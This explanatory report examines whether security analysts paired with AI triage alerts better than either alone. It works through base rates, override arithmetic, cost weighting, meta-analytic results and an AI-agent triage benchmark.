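# Do human-AI teams outperform either alone in security operations?

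## What a security operations centre does and where AI enters

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations staff their own, while others pay a provider that monitors many customers at once. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a yearly survey by the training organisation SANS Institute, found that 79% of SOCs run around the clock and that a fully staffed SOC most often has two to ten people.

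Most of a SOC's work starts with alerts, which are automatic notices that activity on a network or computer matches a pattern typical of attackers. Someone has to decide whether to close each alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. This decision is called alert triage, and SOCs increasingly hand part of it to AI. The usual justification is that an analyst and an AI system together catch more attacks than either would alone. What that would require depends on how analysts handle alerts and how rare real attacks are.

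### From detection rule to verdict

Every alert comes from a detection rule that a vendor or the SOC's own staff set up in advance. One such rule raises an alert when a single machine tries to connect to many ports on other machines within a short time, as intruders do when they look for a way in. The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs and alerts from the SOC's tools, groups related ones and presents them to analysts. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 77% of respondents said that their SOC also responds to problems that users report.

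*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a port-scanning case from a SOC in German-speaking Europe. Over four hours, an internal machine set off 15 alerts, drawn from 2,034 logged events. From the logs alone, this could be an intruder exploring the network. An analyst who checks the asset database, the organisation's register of its equipment, finds that the machine is the server for Nessus, a program that runs scheduled scans for weaknesses, and closes the alert.

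Other alerts lead to an investigation and response. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed one intrusion in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* It took place in November 2021 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. At 03:42 an attacker got into an internal server through a misconfigured database, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off more than a thousand alerts. Analysts opened a ticket, confirmed a malicious download, blocked traffic to and from the server and suspended related machines. On 23 December they restored an image of the server for forensic work and shut it down.

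SOCs typically divide this work into tiers. Tier 1 analysts, mostly junior, do the triage. Tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attackers that no rule has caught. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) reports research at a commercial SOC where the tier 1 analysts were student interns who stayed for four to six months.

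Kersten and colleagues worked with senior analysts there to define 13 checks for tier 1, in four groups. The first group concerns relevance: how specific the rule is, how old it is, and whether the alert falls within the monitoring that the customer has agreed to. The second covers how often the same alert has fired before and which other alerts fired around the same time. The third covers context, such as the related logs, the content of the traffic, the role of the target machine and any change in its behaviour. The fourth covers evidence of the attack itself, including what it would do, where it came from and whether it succeeded.

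Much of this skill is tacit. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts six real cases and about five minutes for each, without AI, which was not part of that SOC's workflow. The analysts reached the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, but correctly explained the cause in only 22 of those 60. Several complained of missing information, nearly all of which was in the logs or the asset database. This was a small group at one SOC, working under time pressure, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, analysts who can't explain their own correct verdicts may find it hard to check an AI system's reasons.

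### Precision, recall and the base rate

Counts from the experiment by Kersten and colleagues also illustrate the standard measures. Ten new tier 1 analysts sorted alerts from a customer's network, to which the researchers had added simulated attacks. Five had learned the 13 checks, and five had only the SOC's ordinary training. The table shows how the ordinary-training group handled alerts for which a senior analyst had set the right answer. For simplicity, it counts every alert that deserved escalation as an attack.

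| | Analyst escalated | Analyst closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 29 | 15 | 44 |
| Harmless | 3 | 53 | 56 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Precision is the share of items flagged as attacks that are real attacks, here 29 of 32, or 91%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the analysts catch, here 29 of 44, or 66%. The F1 score, here 0.76, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. The analysts who had learned the checks also raised three false alarms but caught 39 of the 44 attacks, for a recall of 89% and an F1 score of 0.91.

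The base rate is the share of items in a queue that are real attacks. In the table it is 44%, which is artificial because the researchers injected attacks to make up for the rarity of real ones. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With the same error rates in a queue where one alert in 1,000 was an attack, the ordinary-training group would still catch 66% of attacks, but only about 1% of the alerts they escalated would be real attacks.

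The same thing happens one step earlier, when a detector decides which events become alerts. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. If 10 of 100,000 events are attacks, it flags 9.9 of them on average, along with 1% of the 99,990 harmless events, which is about 1,000. Analysts receive about 1,010 alerts, of which about 10 are real. Recall is 99%, precision is about 1% and the F1 score is about 0.02. The detector classifies 99% of all events correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% correctly, so accuracy is close to useless for judging detectors here.

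This argument goes back to 2000, when Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to the problem. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless events that the detector flags, then

precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When the base rate *b* is tiny, the term with the false-alarm rate *f* is much larger than the other, so improving recall barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

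Triage is in effect a second test, applied to a queue with a far higher base rate than the raw events. Suppose an analyst or an AI system screened the 1,010 alerts with the same 99% and 1% rates, and made its mistakes independently of the detector. About 20 alerts would remain, and about half of them would be real. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, because far more false alarms would remain if the second screener tended to misjudge the same harmless events as the detector.

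### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

A precision of 1% appears in practice as well as in textbooks, at least as one analyst's estimate. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes its title from a lead analyst who told the researchers that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". When they explored this claim in interviews with 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, they found that the term "false positive" covered two different things.

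One is the faulty alert, where the tool reports a security event that didn't happen. The other is what one interviewee called a benign trigger, where the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, rules that detect outdated versions of Java repeatedly and correctly flag the vulnerable software at companies that run a lot of it and have chosen to accept the risk. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the 99%. The two can be hard to tell apart. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

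A better rule can eliminate a faulty alert, but resolving a benign trigger usually takes local knowledge. Analysts at one SOC puzzled over a surge of unusual network traffic until they learned that a new security tool had caused it. Nobody had told them about the tool, even though the networking team sat next to them. An AI system with access to the logs but no information about the tool would have been equally unable to explain the traffic.

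Yang and colleagues quantified this distinction using 115 million network alerts from the Illinois SOC between 2018 and 2022. They classed 49% as benign triggers and at least 27% as failed attack attempts. Only 0.01% were linked to a successful attack. The base rate is therefore one in 10,000 if only successful compromises count as attacks, and more than a quarter if failed attempts count too. Because the base rate depends so heavily on this definition, precision figures from different studies are hard to compare. Despite the volume of alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks that the team examined left no trace in them.

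### How many alerts arrive, and how many nobody investigates

The nine-member Illinois SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and from 2020 onward an automated system handled some of them. These counts are direct measurements, but they come from an unusually open research network. Most of the commonly cited figures for 2025 and 2026 come from surveys by vendors that promise their products will reduce the load.

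A 2025 survey of 1,150 security leaders for the vendor Illumio found that 67% of teams received more than 2,000 alerts a day, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025). The vendor Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 professionals and found 2,992 alerts a day, down from 3,832 in 2024, with 63% left unaddressed, Techzine reported. Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, reported that around 40% of alerts are never investigated, according to Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI*.

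The 2026 figures are no more consistent. A survey of 649 practitioners, commissioned by the vendor Crogl and reported by CIO Dive, put the volume at 4,330 alerts a day, of which organisations investigate 37%. Prophet's next survey, of 250 people, found a median of about 100 alerts a day, with an average of 28% uninvestigated (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). In November, a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI found that 55% of alerts went uninvestigated and that 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*).

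The estimates are imprecise, ranging from 28% to 63%. A few very large organisations account for part of the spread in alert volumes. In Prophet's 2026 data, the mean is close to 1,000 alerts a day, ten times the median. Some respondents may also count alerts before the SIEM has grouped related ones, and others after. The figures do not show a trend either. Prophet's estimate fell from 40% to 28%, but the two surveys used different samples. Davison (2026) nevertheless covered the later survey under the headline *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, which suggests a rise.

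SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, cites the SANS 2025 SOC survey for the finding that two thirds of teams cannot keep pace and nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Crowley's report on that survey contains neither figure, so both deserve caution.

The shortage of hours is easier to believe. In Kohgadai's data, the median time for a thorough investigation is about 45 minutes. At that rate, 100 alerts a day would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts, which is more than most teams of ten can staff if they also have to cover nights and weekends. Sixty percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter.

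### Four ways to divide the decisions

AI can enter this process at several points. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) sort the research into tools that filter out harmless alerts before analysts see them, tools that rank the rest, tools that link related alerts into a single account of an attack, and language models that summarise evidence or draft reports. In Crowley's 2026 survey of 444 practitioners, 79% used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow.

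When comparing human-AI teams with people or AI alone, who makes the decision matters more than the type of tool. In some SOCs, people still decide on their own. In the one that Moosmann and colleagues studied, analysts made every decision themselves, using evidence from rules and databases.

When AI advises on every alert, it attaches a verdict or summary to each one, and an analyst makes the final decision. The analyst can catch an attack that the AI labelled harmless, but can also overturn a correct verdict. This arrangement may save minutes on each alert, but it does not reduce the number of alerts analysts must review. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of AI users require a human to review every verdict before an alert is closed.

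The queue shrinks when AI closes some alerts and humans see only the rest. But if the AI closes an alert about a real attack, analysts won't learn of the attack unless another alert or a user's report reveals it. For alerts, the combined recall of the AI and analysts therefore cannot exceed the recall of the AI's filter, however good the analysts are.

Finally, AI may decide everything while humans audit a sample. The audit can show how often the AI is wrong overall, but it is unlikely to stop a particular attack. If auditors recheck a random 5% of closed alerts, each missed attack has a 5% chance of being rechecked. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of AI users have senior analysts spot-check a sample of verdicts. Respondents could name more than one practice, so this group overlaps with the 57% who review everything, and the figures do not show how many SOCs have settled on each arrangement. No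 respondent gave AI full, unsupervised autonomy.

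## What it means for a team to outperform either alone

An analyst with AI advice may do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Researchers therefore compare the team with both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation means that the team outperforms the human, and complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that it outperforms both.

The usual case for pairing analysts with AI is that the team will outperform either alone (complementarity), but most of the evidence concerns whether it outperforms the analyst alone (augmentation). Testing for complementarity requires an AI-alone arm, in which the AI is scored on the same items with no human involved, and most experiments leave it out. A SOC may have other reasons to keep a person involved, such as legal accountability, but if the aim is to catch more attacks, the team must also outperform the AI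 alone.

### Accuracy, speed, cost and coverage

Suppose an analyst working alone gets 85 of 100 verdicts right and takes 30 minutes on each. The AI alone gets 95 right and takes one minute on each. Together they get 92 right and take ten minutes on each. The team is three times as fast as the analyst and makes about half as many mistakes, but it takes ten times as long as the AI and makes three more mistakes per 100 alerts. A manager who never tests the AI by itself will see only the team's improvement over the analyst.

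Team performance also depends on coverage, the share of alerts that anyone investigates. An analyst who recognises 90% of the attacks she looks at, but has time for only half the queue, catches 45% of all attacks if they are spread evenly. If AI summaries let her get through three quarters of the queue, she catches about 68%, even though her individual verdicts are no more accurate. A trial that gives every participant the same short list of alerts cannot detect this gain, or the loss when a SOC requires a person to review every AI verdict and the queue backs up.

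Human time also costs money. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes a rule trained to choose, for each chest X-ray, between the AI, a radiologist, and a radiologist with AI advice. With no penalty for using human time, the rule involved a radiologist in 94% of test images for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. When each use of a radiologist took 0.02 points off the rule's accuracy score, that share fell to 54%. At a penalty of 0.05 it was 8%, and at 0.10 the AI read every image. The percentages are rough because there were only 65 test images, but the radiologists evidently added so little accuracy that a modest penalty cancelled it.

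### The override condition

Whether an analyst improves on the AI's accuracy depends on how she handles right and wrong verdicts. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's verdict is right. The analyst sees each verdict and either accepts or reverses it. Reversing a right verdict is a harmful override, and *w* is the share of right verdicts that she reverses. Reversing a wrong verdict is a correct override, and *c* is the share of wrong verdicts that she reverses. Triage has only two possible verdicts, close or escalate, so reversing a wrong one always produces the right one. Then

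team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The first term counts the verdicts that the AI got right and the analyst left alone. The second counts those that the AI got wrong and the analyst repaired. Subtracting the AI's own accuracy, *a*, leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *a*·*w*, so the team beats the AI only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *a*·*w*.

In other words, correct overrides must outnumber harmful ones. This gets harder as the AI improves, because the analyst has fewer errors to correct and more chances to reverse a correct verdict. The table shows what an analyst must achieve if she wrongly reverses 2% of correct verdicts (*w* = 0.02).

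| AI accuracy (*a*) | Share of AI errors the analyst must correct (*c*) |
|---|---|
| 80% | more than 8% |
| 90% | more than 18% |
| 95% | more than 38% |
| 98% | more than 98% |
| 99% | impossible (198%) |

At 99% accuracy, the AI gets 9,900 of 10,000 verdicts right, and the analyst wrongly reverses 198 of them. The AI makes only 100 errors, so the team would do worse than the AI alone even if she corrected them all. If she corrected half, she would have to reverse fewer than about one right verdict in 200 for the team to do better. The same formula gives the imaginary team's 92% accuracy if the AI is 95% accurate and the analyst reverses 4% of its right verdicts and 16% of its wrong ones.

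In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a general version of this result and compared it with data from seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians first made their own diagnosis, then saw an AI's, then gave a final answer. Most of the AI systems were simulated. Readers can use the published counts to calculate how many AI errors the clinicians needed to correct, given their harmful overrides, and how many they did correct.

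| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Team | AI errors to correct | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 81% | 66% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 40% | 29% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 82% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 42% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 41% | 63% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 39% | 86% |
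| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 15% | 42% |

The team outperformed the clinicians alone (augmentation) in all seven studies. It outperformed both the clinicians and the AI in only three, and in those three the clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the AI.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that teams in the other four studies fell short mainly because clinicians rejected good advice. When a clinician's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the clinician kept the wrong answer more often than not, including in 238 of 284 cases in the knee study. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But clinicians whose first answer was right kept it at least 84% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. Answering before they saw the AI's answer may have encouraged clinicians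 to reject its advice, and security analysts who see the AI's verdict first could be too quick to accept it when it is wrong.

### When a missed attack costs more than a false alarm

The override condition counts every mistake equally, which no SOC would do. A false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time, while a missed attack can end in stolen data or a shutdown. Suppose a missed attack costs *k* times as much as a false alarm. The team then beats the AI if

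*k* × (attacks rescued − attacks newly missed) > false alarms added − false alarms removed.

Whether a team outperforms the AI alone can depend on the measure. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and that an AI classifies 99% of the alerts correctly, missing 20 attacks and raising 80 false alarms. One analyst rechecks everything the AI closed. She catches 10 of the missed attacks but wrongly reopens 2% of the harmless alerts the AI had closed, or 196. This team misses fewer attacks than the AI alone, but its total errors rise from 100 to 286. Another analyst rechecks only what the AI escalated. He removes 60 of the false alarms but also closes five real attacks, so total errors fall to 45 while missed attacks rise to 25.

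| | Missed attacks | False alarms | Accuracy | Better than the AI alone if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 80 | 99.00% | |
| Analyst rechecks closed alerts | 10 | 276 | 97.14% | *k* is above 19.6 |
| Analyst rechecks escalated alerts | 25 | 20 | 99.55% | *k* is below 12 |

The analyst who rechecks closed alerts makes the team far less accurate, as the override condition predicts for a 99% accurate AI. The SOC is still better off with her if a missed attack is worse than about 20 false alarms. Investigating 20 false alarms takes only about 15 hours, at the 45 minutes each reported in Kohgadai's survey. The analyst who rechecks escalated alerts makes the team more accurate, but the SOC is worse off with him if a missed attack is worse than 12 false alarms.

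The calculation should also include the time the review takes. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) scores teams on their mistakes, weighting misses and false alarms separately, and on the effort of reconciling conflicting advice. Rechecking the 9,840 alerts that the AI closed, at five minutes each, would take 820 hours. The 196 extra false alarms would take another 147. The review would therefore take about 97 analyst hours for each of the ten attacks it recovered. That time is well spent if the attacks are break-ins like the one at the Illinois research centre, but poorly spent if most are attempts that would have failed anyway.

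*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a simulation of a security system with the same trade-off. When analysts could review only 12% of alerts, the system detected 97.1% of attacks and acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, false alarms fell to 0.7% of harmless events, but detection fell to 88.5%, because the simulated analysts were only 90% accurate and now judged every alert. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, full review is the better choice unless a missed attack does more harm than about 1,400 false alarms. If one event in ten is an attack, that threshold drops to about 12. These results come from assumed error rates, not observations of real analysts, but they show that whether more human review helps depends on both *k* and the base rate.

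Since organisations disagree about *k*, an experiment is more useful if it shows which arrangement performs best at each value. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops a statistical method for this and applies it to 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Seeing it did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

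The bail study also had to deal with missing outcomes, a problem familiar to SOCs. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released without it. Likewise, when an analyst closes an alert, nobody usually learns whether it was an attack. A SOC's own records will therefore tend to overstate the accuracy of whoever closes the alerts, whether human or AI. Estimating recall requires items with known answers, such as simulated attacks, or a thorough second look at a sample of closed alerts.

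### The argument for human review

Ndichu and colleagues summarise what each side is supposed to bring to the team. Analysts contribute contextual judgment, creative thinking about attackers and the ability to recognise threats unlike anything in the AI's training data. AI contributes the capacity to process large volumes of data and pick out anomalies. Stated as an argument, the case for human review runs as follows:

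1. Analysts and AI make different mistakes.
2. Analysts can tell which AI verdicts are wrong.
3. They keep the skill to do so.
4. Attackers cannot cause mistakes that both make.

Therefore, the team beats either alone.

Each premise has a consequence for the override rates. If analysts and AI made identical mistakes, analysts would correct none of the AI's errors, and *c* would be zero. If their mistakes differed but analysts couldn't tell which verdicts were wrong, analysts would reverse right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, making the team less accurate than the AI alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Loss of skill would lower *c* over the years, even if it started high. An attacker whose disguise fooled both analysts and AI would reduce *c* to zero for the alerts that matter most, whatever its average.

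The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that analysts' correct overrides outweigh their harmful ones, with missed attacks given their proper weight. Being fairly good at spotting wrong verdicts is not enough. The fourth premise is stronger than it needs to be. No defence rules out shared mistakes, but the argument still holds if attackers can't cause them often or easily enough to cancel the benefit of review. The argument also depends on analysts having time to check the verdicts.

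An analyst and an AI are likely to make different mistakes when they have different information. One example is the port-scanning alert described by Moosmann and colleagues, which could not be explained from the logs alone. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built inside a working SOC. They had it gather evidence and draft reports but left the decision to analysts, because it depended on knowledge of the organisation. Connecting the AI to the SOC's asset database can improve its verdicts, however, and leave the analyst with less to add.

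Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. In their model, a perfectly rational person who knew the overlap would never do worse with the AI's help than the better of the two alone, and would beat both unless the AI already had all of her evidence. Under this model, when real teams fall short, the cause is therefore how people combine the evidence. They may treat the AI's opinion as independent confirmation when it rests on the same facts as their own, and so count those facts twice. They may also give the AI too little weight.

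Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with AI help. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would have done better alone than the team did. With a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the team and the AI alone performed about equally well. Alex Moehring of Purdue University found both errors among professional radiologists, as he explained in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The AI outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did no better on average than those without.

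A related model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) implies that a team can outperform either alone only when the AI's ability falls within a certain range. Above that range, the AI does better without the human. When overlap is high, the range also has a lower limit, below which the AI's advice does more harm than good. The range narrows as overlap grows, so a team is least promising when the analyst reads the same logs as a very capable AI.

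The most direct test of the first two premises comes from outside security operations. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three paid raters, working without AI help, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Their mistakes clearly differed, as the argument requires. The raters alone were right on 12.7% of questions, and the model alone on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

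Raters found it much harder to tell which answers were wrong. When they saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model got wrong and rose on the others. With this help, the raters no longer made many of the corrections that had made them useful. The researchers did not treat this comparison as proof of cause and effect. The figures also may not carry over to analysts, because the researchers chose questions that are hard for models and the raters were not specialists. But the experiment shows that the first premise can hold without the second.

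Analysts may spot an AI's wrong verdicts more easily when its stated confidence is more informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's when the confidence was more informative. A SOC choosing between two AI products with similar accuracy therefore has reason to prefer the one whose confidence better predicts whether it is right.

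### What experiments find on average

The best-known evidence on complementarity is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

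| Comparison | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two (complementarity) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Complementarity, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Complementarity, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did considerably better with AI's help, but on average the team did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The most important finding for SOCs is that teams outperformed both when the human was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

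In one set of experiments in the sample, the team outperformed both people and the AI on one task but fell short of the AI alone on another. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was 73% accurate on each. At classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, with correct overrides of the AI exceeding harmful ones by 17 per 100 items. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, with harmful overrides exceeding correct ones by 4 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

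Explanations of the AI's answers and displays of its confidence made no significant difference on average, but the kind of task did. Decisions between fixed options, which include alert triage, showed losses (*g* = −0.27). Creative tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19, though it was not statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the pooled result mostly describes that arrangement. Only three experiments gave humans and AI separate parts of a task.

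The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result for any particular SOC. The baseline also makes teams look a little worse than they are, especially when the human and the AI are evenly matched, because picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact tends to pick the luckier one.

An anonymous referee raised a more fundamental objection to an early draft, recorded in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare and damaging errors, which average performance does not capture. This matters in security because a team could have lower average accuracy and still be worth having if analysts caught the few mistakes that lead to a breach. Whether analysts correctly override the AI on those particular alerts has to be tested.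 In the earlier example, the analyst's review was justified only because she caught half of the missed attacks. If she had caught one in 20, *k* would have had to exceed 196 to justify it.

Because the experiments end in mid-2023, most of the AI in them predates today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which was an early hint of a change. A later synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), does not support that hint. It covered only generative AI and used AI agents to search for studies and extract the data. By October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier sample.

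Teams again beat humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of human or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the shortfall has not clearly grown, and the effect shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with an AI-alone measure, so more than 90% of the evidence on generative AI cannot be used to test for complementarity. The synthesis also mixes outcomes such as speed, accuracy and creative quality, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

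In the 2026 data, teams did better on both measures when humans and AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the suspicion that having a person recheck complete AI verdicts is a poor way to combine the two. But it is only a correlation, and may reflect other differences between those experiments and the rest.

### Combining independent judgments

A large study of medical diagnosis found a much more favourable result. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already made of 2,133 written cases on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and groups made up only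 of physicians or only of models. Adding even one physician improved every model's results, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

In this study, each physician and model worked independently, and a formula combined their lists of diagnoses. A diagnosis earned a full point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on its source's accuracy. Suppose a model with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a physician with a weight of 1 lists only the clot. Pneumonia scores 1.2 and the clot scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the clot wins, even though the more accurate source ranked pneumonia first.

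The method works because physicians and models failed on different cases. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The physicians only had to give their own answer, not notice that the model was wrong, so the study relied on the first premise of the argument for human review and depended little on the second. But in most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's answer and then had to decide whether to believe it, which can turn right answers into wrong ones and lead people to repeat the AI's mistakes.

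It also helped that the questions were open-ended. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, two sources that are both wrong will usually give different answers, so agreement between them is strong evidence that they are right. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the advantage applies particularly to such questions, as opposed to yes/no decisions. Working out what an intruder did on a network is open-ended, but deciding whether to close an alert is a yes/no decision. Agreement is weaker evidence there, because two people who are both wrong will always give the same answer.

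On a yes/no verdict, a weighted vote between one analyst and one AI always matches the verdict of whichever has more weight, so it can't outperform both. Adding a second analyst can make the vote more accurate than any one member. If an AI is right 95% of the time, two analysts are each right 90% of the time, and all three err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But some alerts are hard for everyone. If each analyst were right only half the time on the alerts the AI got wrong, while still averaging 90% overall, and the two analysts otherwise erred independently, the majority would be right 95.7% of the time. That is barely better than the AI alone, and the SOC would have to pay two analysts to investigate every alert.

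A team can also take one human answer and one AI answer and use their confidence to choose between them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions about facts, long documents and deception. It raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence did little to identify those questions. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even with the best-performing selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

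The diagnosis study probably overstates how much a hospital or a SOC could gain from teaming people with models. Editors chose its cases partly for their educational value, which may have excluded routine cases, and its models are more than two years old. Adding physicians helped the best model least, so it would presumably help stronger models even less.

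## How AI working alone compares with people and with teams

The argument for human review is based on the premise that analysts and AI make different mistakes. The direct test is to have both judge the same alerts separately and compare which ones each gets wrong. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well AI agents triage alerts, but neither tested analysts on the same alerts. People and AI do attempt the same problems in hacking contests and penetration tests, but those problems involve breaking into systems, which is a different job from triage.

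### Five common agent designs on the same alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark built from four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. The researchers replayed the logs through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. An AI agent receives one alert at a time, searches the logs and other alerts for evidence, and closes or escalates the alert.

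The researchers first tested five common ways of running a language model, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the simplest, the model read the alert, made up to three searches and gave a verdict. In the second, it used each result to choose its next search, and the third repeated that process three times and took a majority vote. In the other two, the model reviewed its own verdict, either by critiquing it or by writing and answering questions to check it.

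All five designs missed a large share of the attack alerts. The simplest did best, missing 40.4%. The one with checking questions missed 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert. The junior analysts tested by Kersten and colleagues missed 34% or 11%, depending on their training, but they judged different alerts from a different network.

The investigation logs point to three causes. First, the agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing had happened. The design that let each result guide the next search wrongly closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. A search may come back empty because the agent looked up the wrong address or hour. This habit is easy to overlook when most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records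 led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks.

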